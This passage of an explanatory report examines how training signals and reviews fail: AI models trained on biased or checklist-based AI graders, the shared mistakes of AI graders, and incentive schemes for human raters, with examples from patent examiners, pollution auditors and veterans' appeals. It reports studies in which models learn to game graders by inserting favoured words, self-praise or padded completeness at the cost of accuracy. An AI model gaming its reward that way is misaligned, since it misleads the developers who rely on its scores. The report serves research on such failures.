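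The effect of a grader's bias on a model in training is hard to study because real graders have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of an open-ended answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) worked around this by adding one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores of a larger one and added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a particular format, good wishes to the reader, and praise for the answer itself. They also kept the score without the bonus to see when the two scores began to diverge.

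In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The table shows how some of the models performed on separate tests of the skill they had trained on.

| Training | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary grader | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
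| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With a bonus for self-praise, training left the model worse than it had been at the start on both tests.

In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit the grader's bias towards the favoured words at about training step 116, but its bias towards self-praise only at step 478. Wang and colleagues found that in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, whereas self-praise was more common in bad ones. Ordinary training therefore encouraged the words and discouraged self-praise until the model had discovered the bonus. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous features for a grader to favour are those that often accompany quality, such as length and tidy formatting.

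The bonus of 0.5 was a very strong bias, because the researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.5 without the bonus as a success. The experiment shows how a model exploits a biased grader, but not how biased ordinary graders are.

### Learning the checklist

A checklist replaces one hard judgment with many easier ones. If criterion *k* has weight *w*<sub>k</sub>, and *s*<sub>k</sub> is 1 when the grader ticks it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

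$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a grader scores answers to a question about a drug on five equally weighted criteria, each met by mentioning a particular topic. A long answer that mentions all five topics but gets the dose wrong scores 100%, while a shorter answer that covers four of them correctly scores 80%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using an AI grader to score its answers against checklists. Some runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers using the same checklists.

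Before training, the researchers compared five possible graders with this panel. All five wrongly ticked criteria more often than they wrongly left them blank. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly ticked 10.3% of criteria and wrongly left 6.8% blank. For one Qwen model, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. People who check outputs also tend to let errors through, but rejecting an output often takes them more work than accepting it. An AI grader needs about as many tokens to leave a box blank as to tick it, so saving effort probably doesn't explain why these graders lean toward ticking.

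Training made the weaker grader's mistakes matter more. The model's score from that grader rose sharply, but its score from the panel soon levelled off. In medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly earned ticks early on and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

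The grader's mistakes resemble those of someone skimming. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted something vaguer than the criterion or merely related to it.

A better grader therefore helped a great deal, but it didn't fix the checklists. Graders using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without it preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the two methods gave opposite results on at least 64% of them. Training had made answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. No criterion had a negative weight, so a false sentence lost points only if some criterion happened to rule it out.

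The judges without a checklist were also AI models, so their preferences can be wrong too. But AI graders often favour longer answers, and the criteria that improved most tended to go with longer answers, so a bias towards length is an unlikely explanation for why these judges preferred the untrained model.

Researchers are trying several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the checklist at each training step. This makes the checklist harder to memorize, but it can't add qualities that the checklist never included. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in the checklist before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training and uses a stronger model to look for "vacuous credit", points that the content of the answer doesn't support.

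### When experts barely agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. In their first scores, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

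The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion matched this choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

A score of 60% is weak evidence of any skill. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% on 92 pairs about half the time. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning makes pure luck less likely. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats, and all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance, as models that were only guessing usually would.

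Changing the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the bias but doesn't make a model better at judging the proposals. The models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

The models' other main fault seems to be favoring proposals that better answer the question they were given. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, but the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well it did so. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models often explained their choice by which one answered it better. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same test conditions as the 60%, it was right on only about four of the 18, much worse than a coin flip. When the researchers hid the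 question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, which may lead the models to reward the same obedience in what they grade.

In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the humans had discussed their scores and the models had not. A co-author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, so they were hurried too, and 17% of their disagreements came from a misreading by one of them. The 77% therefore isn't a ceiling on what careful experts could achieve.

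Models do much better when an experiment can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on AI research problems, with measured results after each one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to a more than fourfold one. In a separate Anthropic experiment, AI systems acting as researchers developed methods for reducing measurable faults such as deception, and these beat the methods of 28 experienced people. Neither study tested grading, but they suggest that models struggle with proposals less because they are ignorant of research than because they have no result to check their judgment against.

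In the approval study, the automated check caught many more dangerous commands than people did, but the danger was clearly recognisable. For a task like that, a developer has good reason to replace hurried people with an AI grader. The *TASTE* results don't support doing the same for research proposals.

### The same mistake on every item

A developer who doesn't trust one grader can ask several. If three graders are each right 89% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right with probability

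$$0.89^3 + 3\times 0.89^2\times 0.11 \approx 0.966$$

Laddha and colleagues formed such juries from their five best graders, which were about this accurate, and gained only 0.06 percentage points. The graders must have been wrong largely on the same items. All five came from two model families, so more varied juries might do better. An error in the answer key would also count against every grader at once. When the researchers had graders criticise each other's verdicts instead, accuracy fell in every version they tried.

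Mahmoud and colleagues' cheap grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made the different kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a second grader may have the same weaknesses as the first, though it doesn't prove that the two failed on the same answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction-following task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another AI model, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would therefore have chosen the self-praising model.

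Human raters also share biases, but seldom so completely. If each of a thousand raters misreads a criterion 10% of the time, those who read it correctly usually outvote the rest. But a single AI grader that misreads the criterion can mis-mark every answer in the dataset, and training then steers the model toward answers that exploit the error.

AI graders don't get tired, and no pay rules push them to hurry. They still favor answers that look good, and there is still a temptation to save money on careful checking, though that choice is now the developer's. AI graders can also repeat one mistake across the whole dataset.

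A consistent mistake is at least easier to correct. If a grader always gives credit for the dose, even when an answer leaves it out, a single test answer with no dose can reveal the mistake, provided somebody thinks to test for it. The developer can then change the prompt and regrade a million answers, which would be far too expensive with human graders.

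## How can careful rating be paid for when there is no answer key?

Two people can read a pair of replies closely and still disagree about which is kinder or clearer, so a developer who marks one rater wrong may be punishing an honest opinion. If the developer accepts every label instead, careless raters earn as much as careful ones.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix each rater's labels with other people's and with AI-generated data, so the quality of the finished model reveals almost nothing about one rater's work. Developers have to check raters some other way, and each way of checking gives raters a reason to do something a little different from judging well.

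### Items with known answers

Seeded items, whose answers the developer already knows, give raters a reason to read the whole queue as long as they can't tell which items are seeded.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, so that a wrong label indicates carelessness rather than a difference in taste, and the question should look like the rest of the queue. To find candidates, they take the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

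The researchers tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person judged which reply was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were seeded, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the seeded pairs looked ordinary. For the other half, the same two pairs included a line telling people which reply to choose, a common attention check in surveys.

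| Seeded items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if both seeded items right | If at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated better raters from worse ones by 11 points, and the other items separated them by 7. With only 45 people in each half, that four-point difference could easily be chance. Every rater saw seeded items and was offered the same bonus, so the experiment shows how well the items sort raters but not whether they make anyone more careful.

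Raters who recognize the seeded items can read those carefully and skim the rest. They can immediately recognize an item that contains an explicit instruction. They can also identify seeded items by comparing notes if the developer keeps reusing a small set, and the golden-questions paper recommends a few tens to a hundred items.

When test items are chosen by a reward model's confidence, raters can sometimes pass by using a shortcut. If the reward model favours long answers, many of its most confident choices will be long, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidates, and those experts could keep some items where the shorter answer is better. A developer can also create a test item by putting a wrong date into a good answer. The right verdict is then certain, but only a rater who checks the date will reach it.

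### Comparison with an expert

Alternatively, an expert can label some of the rater's items again. Suppose a rater's careful share is *s*, and the rater flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater prefers the first answer with probability *p*, and the expert prefers it with probability *p*<sub>e</sub>, Liu and colleagues show that the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+2s\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

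If a careful rater and an expert each have an independent 90% chance of picking the better output, they agree 82% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On a closer comparison, where each has a 60% chance, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 52% of the time. The gap between the careful rater and the coin-flipper is then 16 times smaller, so the developer needs roughly 256 times as many checks to measure it equally well.

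Many real comparisons are close. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test needs 100 to 500 checked labels to reliably tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on some items. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. The developer might do just as well to pay experts for all the rating, but would still need a way to check their work.

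A rater whose pay depends on matching the expert's ratings also has a reason to learn the expert's taste. If the expert likes short answers, a rater who prefers more detail loses money by saying so. The developer may then be paying many people to reproduce one person's opinions.

### Showing the same item twice

Liu and colleagues prefer to compare raters with themselves. The developer repeats some items later in the queue and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. They put the probability of a match at

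$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{s(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ is the chance that even a careful rater is in effect guessing the second time. With δ = 0.02, the value in their simulations, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of choices, one who is careful on 80% of items repeats 89%, and one who always flips a coin repeats 50%. This works equally well on items that divide people, and the developer doesn't need an expert.

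Dsouza and Kovatchev's classroom study suggests that careful people may be less consistent than that, although the format changed between its two rounds. If a careful rater repeats a choice 80% of the time, δ is 0.4, and the check is slightly less informative than an expert's opinion on the clear comparisons above.

The coin-flip model leaves out a bigger problem, which is that a rater who always picks the longer answer repeats every choice perfectly without reading anything. Swapping the positions of the two answers when the item is repeated catches a rater who always clicks on the left, but not this one. Raters may also remember an item and copy their earlier choice.

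At least one project has paid for consistency. In *CRACKS* (2024), online workers labelled geological faults in images for $0.12 per image. They also received $1 for every batch in which their consistency score passed a threshold. A worker who labelled all 400 images could earn up to $20 from these bonuses, on top of about $71 in other pay.

### Paying raters to agree with one another

A developer with no expert to check labels can pay raters when their labels match, but this rewards them for guessing the common answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognizes the species but doubts that others will is more likely to match them by writing just "lynx".

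The same thing can happen with safety violations. Suppose 10% of answers contain one, and careful raters flag 70% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. When a careful rater thinks an answer contains a violation, the chance that a careful colleague would flag it too is only 45%, because the first rater may be mistaken or the second may miss it. A rater paid for agreement can therefore expect to earn more by not flagging the answer.

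Peer prediction rules are meant to fix this by paying raters for how well their answers predict other people's, not just for how often the answers match. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes two that suit this example. The "peer truth serum" divides the reward for agreement by how common the label is, so agreeing on a rare label pays more. Under "correlated agreement", a rater gains a point for matching a colleague's label on the same item and loses a point if the rater's label for that item matches the colleague's label for a different item. The subtraction cancels any agreement that comes from using the same label all the time.

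The table shows the average score per item when all the other raters are careful and honest.

| Payment rule | Rater who reports honestly | Rater who never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Honest rating earns more on average under both of the more elaborate rules, but Zhang and colleagues show that an all-or-nothing bonus can undo this. In the example, the peer truth serum gives its highest score when two raters both flag an answer. If only that score earns a bonus, a rater who flags everything wins it on 11.5% of items, compared with 5.1% for an honest rater. For tasks with two labels, they propose fixing in advance how often each label should appear. The program then randomly flips any excess labels before scoring, so a rater gains nothing by overusing the common one.

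A comparison between two answers is different because neither starts out as the common choice. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that simple agreement pay can then encourage honesty. A rater who finds one answer better should expect a colleague to agree more often than not, provided nothing marks either answer as the favourite beforehand. But raters can see which answer is longer. If 40% of verdicts go blindly to the longer answer, as in the earlier example, a careful rater who prefers the shorter one should expect a colleague to agree only 41% of the time. Agreement pay would then push even careful raters toward length. The researchers tested their rule on simulated data and a survey of sushi preferences, not on raters paid by it.

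Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for raters who each compare only one pair. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak, so a third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rater therefore earns a bonus if one colleague prefers C to B and pays a penalty if another prefers C to A. If the rater prefers B instead, the bonus and penalty swap. Someone who chooses without reading breaks even on average.

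### When everyone takes the same shortcut

These rules assume that raters have nothing to report except their opinion of quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays and could instead base their reports on length or formatting, which they can see at a glance. They prove that a payment rule can't guarantee that honest, careful rating pays best if it uses only the raters' reports and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how their opinions are related.

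Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. Two of them agree on 68% of answer pairs, and correlated agreement pays each about 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per pair. If they all pick the longer answer instead, they always agree, and each earns 0.50 per pair without reading the answers.

The researchers then add a trusted reviewer, such as a teaching assistant, who checks some items. The developer could pay raters for matching the reviewer on those items and use peer prediction for the rest. Suppose a match with the reviewer pays 1, and picking the longer answer matches the reviewer half the time. The reviewer must then check more than about 52% of items for raters to earn more when everyone works carefully than when everyone picks the longer answer.

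If the developer pays a flat rate for unchecked items, the shortcut earns nothing extra on them. Careful work then earns 0.30 more than the shortcut on each checked item, and a large enough reward can make it worthwhile even when checks are rare. Gao and colleagues show that this holds quite generally, and that the flat-rate rule needs fewer trusted checks than the peer-prediction methods they know of. They report that the rule worked well over three years of peer grading in a large class.

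Peer prediction also did poorly in an experiment with real payments. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, play repeated games in groups of three or four. Each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and reported which it was. Under the first payment rule, players earned the most if they all claimed to have M&M's, and the share of games in which they settled on this rose from 8% to about 46%. Two other rules made such coordination harder or less profitable, but players did not settle on honest reporting in any of those games. When the researchers paid a flat rate instead, two-thirds of players told the truth throughout.

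Players could see their group's earlier reports, which made it easier to coordinate, while the flat-rate players played alone. More importantly, looking at the candy took no effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether peer prediction can get a lazy rater to read. It does show that peer prediction can tempt people to report dishonestly when they would have been honest without an incentive.

Other studies are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues cite one in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a peer-prediction rule rewarded honesty. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 Prolific participants made forecasts. Those who earned more for matching a separate team of expert forecasters were about as accurate as those paid for matching the actual outcome, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. But rewarding matches with experts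 is more like checking answers against an expert's than rewarding agreement among peers. After reviewing over 25 such payment rules, Lehmann finds the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, partly because most are too complicated to explain to the people being paid.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models, which may follow a complicated rule more easily than people. The usual proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs. The paper shows that this assumption is unnecessary when the group is large and varied, but AI graders often make the same mistakes, so a varied group may be hard to find.

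### How should pay depend on the checks?

Once the developer has a way to check raters, it still has to turn the results into pay. Liu and colleagues treat this as a principal-agent problem. The developer announces how pay will depend on *n* checked items, and the rater then chooses a careful share *s*. If the rater receives a payment *w*, the two payoffs are

$$U_{\text{rater}}=G(w)-E(s),\qquad U_{\text{developer}}=\mu(s)-w$$

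Here *G* is what the money is worth to the rater, *E* is the effort, and μ is what the data are worth to the developer. The rater dislikes risk, so each extra dollar is worth less to them the more they have. Effort rises with the careful share, and each equal increase in that share takes at least as much added effort as the one before.

A developer who could see *s* directly would simply pay for the level it wanted. With only *n* checks, it does worse, and Liu and colleagues study how fast this loss shrinks as *n* grows. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, and the loss shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. Under a pass-or-fail contract, the rater gets a bonus for passing at least a set number of checks. The loss then shrinks only as

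$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to 25% of its original size with linear pay and to about 44% with a pass-or-fail bonus. Cutting it to 10% takes 1,000 checks with linear pay and about 5,400 with the bonus.

The difference comes from luck. Both contracts leave part of the rater's pay to chance, and a rater who dislikes risk wants extra money for that. With linear pay, good and bad luck average out over more checks. A long pass-or-fail test would remove most of the risk only if the rater stayed well above the cut-off. But as the test gets longer and more accurate, a wide safety margin becomes wasted effort, so the rater reads a little less and ends up closer to the cut-off. Some raters who do what the developer wants therefore still miss the bonus through bad luck.

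No contract can improve on the 1/*n* rate in this model. But the rates describe how the loss shrinks as the number of checks grows, and don't show which contract is better with only 20 checks. Liu and colleagues also note that if raters could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink much faster. A rater who didn't mind risk would need no extra pay for taking it on, so the loss would disappear however few checks there were.

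The golden-questions paper gives a reason to keep the cut-off anyway: it gives the developer clearer control over how careful raters choose to be. Neither contract can fix a bad check. If raters can pass by always picking the longer answer, they will be paid for doing so under either contract.

### What seeded errors do to the cost of review

In the earlier review example, a careful review cost the rater $1.67 and brought in about three cents. Suppose the developer now makes seeded errors 10% of the queue and scores all of them. The average gain becomes

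$$0.10\times0.8\times(25+0.50)+0.90\times0.02\times0.8\times(0.05\times25+0.50)\approx2.07$$

or $2.07, so careful review pays. Nearly all of the gain comes from the seeded errors, because bad outputs are now much more common and the rater is certain to pay for missing a seeded one.

But the example relies on a $25 penalty for a task that pays less than $2. At $20 an hour, 100 reviews earn $167. A careful rater who misses two of the ten seeded errors loses $50, and a rater who misses all ten loses $250. Few people would accept these terms. If the penalty is capped at the pay for that one item, the gain from careful review drops to about $0.18, and seeded errors would have to make up about 96% of the queue to make careful review worthwhile.

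A $25 bonus for each seeded error found creates the same incentive without the fine. It costs the developer about $200 per 100 items, more than the original wages. Lowering the base pay would offset this but make the rater's income depend on chance. In a batch of 20 items with two seeded errors, even a careful rater misses both 4% of the time. The developer would also have to seed good answers, or raters could collect every bonus by flagging every item.

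The prospect of future work can replace most of the penalty. If keeping a contract is worth $1,000 more to a rater than taking the next-best job, an extra 2.5% risk of losing it matters about as much as a $25 fine. Dismissing raters at random for single misses would soon remove careful ones too, so it is better to count misses over a longer period. A rater who spends five minutes on each item sees 480 items in a 40-hour week, including 48 seeded errors. Suppose the developer requires raters to find at least 29 of these errors. A careful rater who finds 80% would fail less than once in a thousand weeks, and one who skims everything and finds 40% would pass less than once in a hundred.

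A rater who reads three-quarters of the items carefully and skims the rest would still pass about 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues' model predicts this trimming.

Reputation works in a similar way. The candy experiment was open only to Mechanical Turk workers who had done more than 100 tasks and had over 95% of their work approved, requirements the paper calls common. A worker whose task is rejected can therefore lose access to later tasks as well as that day's pay. But this rewards care only if employers reject careless work and approve careful work. Few of the US data workers surveyed in 2025 found their employers' standards completely clear.

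### Do performance bonuses improve the work?

Experiments with online workers have had mixed results. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Mechanical Turk workers proofread better when offered a large enough bonus for good work, across a wide range of quality thresholds. The study also found that workers on flat pay may already behave as if their pay depended on quality, because they fear having their work rejected, so adding a bonus may appear to have little effect.

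*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found no clear benefit from offering raters a bonus for accuracy. Without AI help, raters were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% of the time with one. With AI help, raters offered the bonus were slightly less accurate than those who weren't. Both differences could be due to chance. The bonus also didn't significantly reduce raters' over-reliance on the AI. Beck and colleagues found no clear effect from a bonus either.

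One possible explanation is that more effort helps with some tasks but not others. A proofreader who looks longer will usually find more errors, but a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim may gain little from a second reading. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling, reports that the effect of bonuses depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. It also warns that relying too heavily on pay can crowd out curiosity and other motives, and recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes.

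Researchers have not settled on how large a bonus should be. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on people making decisions with AI help and found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. It also found that researchers often set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb, so a null result may mean only that the bonus was too small.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) used stakes that a real platform could afford. Participants received $2 for ten items, gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. They could also choose "unsure", which left the bonus unchanged. The bonus couldn't fall below zero, which protected the base pay but meant that participants with no bonus lost nothing by guessing wrong.

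The same study also discouraged skimming with a timer. Participants couldn't answer until it had run for as long as an average adult needs to read the explanation, plus ten seconds. Raters can still skim and then look at their phones, but they can't use the time saved to finish more paid items.

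## Which safeguards for careful review have worked in courts and agencies?

Most of these payment schemes have had only short trials with online workers. Courts and government agencies have tried simpler safeguards, such as extra time, outside audits and written reasons, on real decisions. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards well.

### More time for each case

US patent examiners grant more patents when a promotion cuts the time they have for each application. Whether more time is worth paying for depends on the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. This cost is easier to estimate for drugs, because a weak patent can keep cheaper generic copies off the market.

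*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) compares two kinds of drug patent. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and later patents secondary features, such as a slow-release version. An examiner can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, but has to search much more widely to decide whether a slow-release version was obvious. If examiners are short of time, their review of secondary patents should suffer more.

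The researchers used the European Patent Office's decision on the same invention as a benchmark. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points, against an average of 86%. For active ingredients it fell by about two points, which could be due to chance. The share had been steady before the promotion, and it rose gradually towards the end of the following year.

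The closest thing to a direct test of adding time came in February 2010, when the US patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application. Promotions, by contrast, only reduce examiners' time. After the change, the European patent office agreed with more of the US office's secondary drug patents, but its agreement on active-ingredient patents did not change.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if examiners had 50% more time for one year's 23,418 secondary drug applications.

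| Effect | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra examination | $20 million | not reported |
| Savings from fewer lawsuits | $32 million | $4 million to $47 million |
| Lower prices for people who would have bought the drugs anyway | $3.9 billion | $2.5 billion to $5.3 billion |
| Value of additional purchases at the lower prices | $90 million | $58 million to $122 million |

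The extra time costs about $850 per application. Savings on lawsuits would probably cover this, although savings at the low end of the range would not.

The billions come from a longer series of estimates. Examiners would grant about 13 percentage points fewer patents, so the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Lawsuits would have removed about two-thirds of those days anyway, which leaves 52. Across roughly 119 newly approved drugs a year, that is about 17 years of earlier competition. The researchers assume that competition halves the price.

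Most of that $3.9 billion moves from drug companies to their customers. A policymaker who cares about drug prices may count all of it, but the net gain to society is closer to the $90 million. Lower profits may also discourage research. On a pessimistic estimate from earlier work, the change would lead to 1.1 fewer new drugs. Each lost drug would have to be worth $3.5 billion to cancel the savings to consumers, but only about $80 million to cancel the net gain. Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether the reform would be a net gain once the lost research is included.

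The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right not to examine applications more closely, because few patents ever matter commercially and it is cheaper to let courts examine the ones that do. Frakes and Wasserman responded in another article, reviewed in Jotwell, that covered patents of all kinds. They estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million. About $600 million of the savings would come from fewer lawsuits and other challenges. The other $300 million depends on examiners needing fewer rounds of argument with applicants, and without it the reform would roughly break even or lose a little. The reviewer also asks whether the office could hire thousands of equally good examiners, and whether $660 million is too low an estimate for an agency that spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents.

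The drug results suggest giving raters extra time for answers that need research, rather than the same extra time for every answer. Lemley's argument is weaker for ratings used in training, because a bad patent that nobody uses does little harm, but a bad rating on an obscure question can still slightly change how a model answers other people.

More time also won't make a rater who intends to skim review more carefully. The patent examiners apparently used their extra time, but they have careers to protect and must sign their decisions.

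### Auditors whom the factory can't choose

Gujarat, a state in western India, requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness risked losing customers. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

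In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

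Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% of factories exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. The drop was still 19 points after the researchers adjusted for factories that didn't submit an audit.

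Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more pollution at the factories with the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed.

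The researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money helped, but it probably wasn't the main reason auditors were honest. Visiting a factory and collecting real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the gap in pay between the most and least accurate groups was 17,500, so an auditor who invented the numbers would still have made more money on that one audit. Auditors had also reported more pollution in the first year, when there was no stated penalty. They may have feared losing their licence or getting no further assignments.

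The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer that hires a firm to test its own model and can hire a more lenient one next time. A milder version of the problem arises when a vendor that supplies paid ratings also reports on their quality. The developer could pay another firm a fixed fee to recheck a random sample of the ratings without showing it the first vendor's verdicts.

AI outputs are easier to recheck than smoke in one respect, because a saved answer doesn't change between visits. But raters mostly lack instruments like those the Gujarat engineers had. An independent auditor can judge whether a quotation is accurate much more reliably than whether a reply is kind.

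### A review programme that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides cases in which veterans dispute a ruling on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection as a natural experiment covering almost 600,000 cases. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned decisions or sent them back. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office.

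Over the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error. That doesn't by itself disprove the accuracy rate, since veterans probably appeal the weakest decisions. If they appealed 60 of every 1,000 decisions and the court sent back 45, that would be 4.5% of all decisions. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is much harder to explain away.

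The method of counting errors helps explain the programme's results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the programme again in 2023. *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* describes reviewers who look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the review team and its chief must agree that there is an error before the team tells the judge, who may ignore it. The Board didn't check whether judges had corrected the errors.

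Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts have a flaw that would lead the court to send the case back, and only six of those flaws are beyond dispute. The reviewers count only those six as errors, and the Board reports 94% accuracy. If judges correct half of the six, 27 flawed decisions still go out. A stricter reviewer would prevent more of them, but each additional error counted would lower the score the Board shows to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude that the wish for a high accuracy figure worked against correcting mistakes.

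The court often sends a decision back because the judge explained it badly, even though the decision may have been right about the veteran's claim. This is still a failure the review was supposed to prevent, since a better explanation might have spared the veteran another round of litigation. GAO has since reported that the Board is working on monthly reports that show judges which of their decisions the court sent back.

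A developer can make the same mistake by asking a vendor's senior reviewers to flag only obvious errors and then treating the pass rate as the accuracy of the data. It would learn more from reviewers who judge the answer before they see the rater's verdict. To test whether the reviews improve the raters' work, it could give feedback from the reviews to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves' later work.

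### Reasons before the verdict

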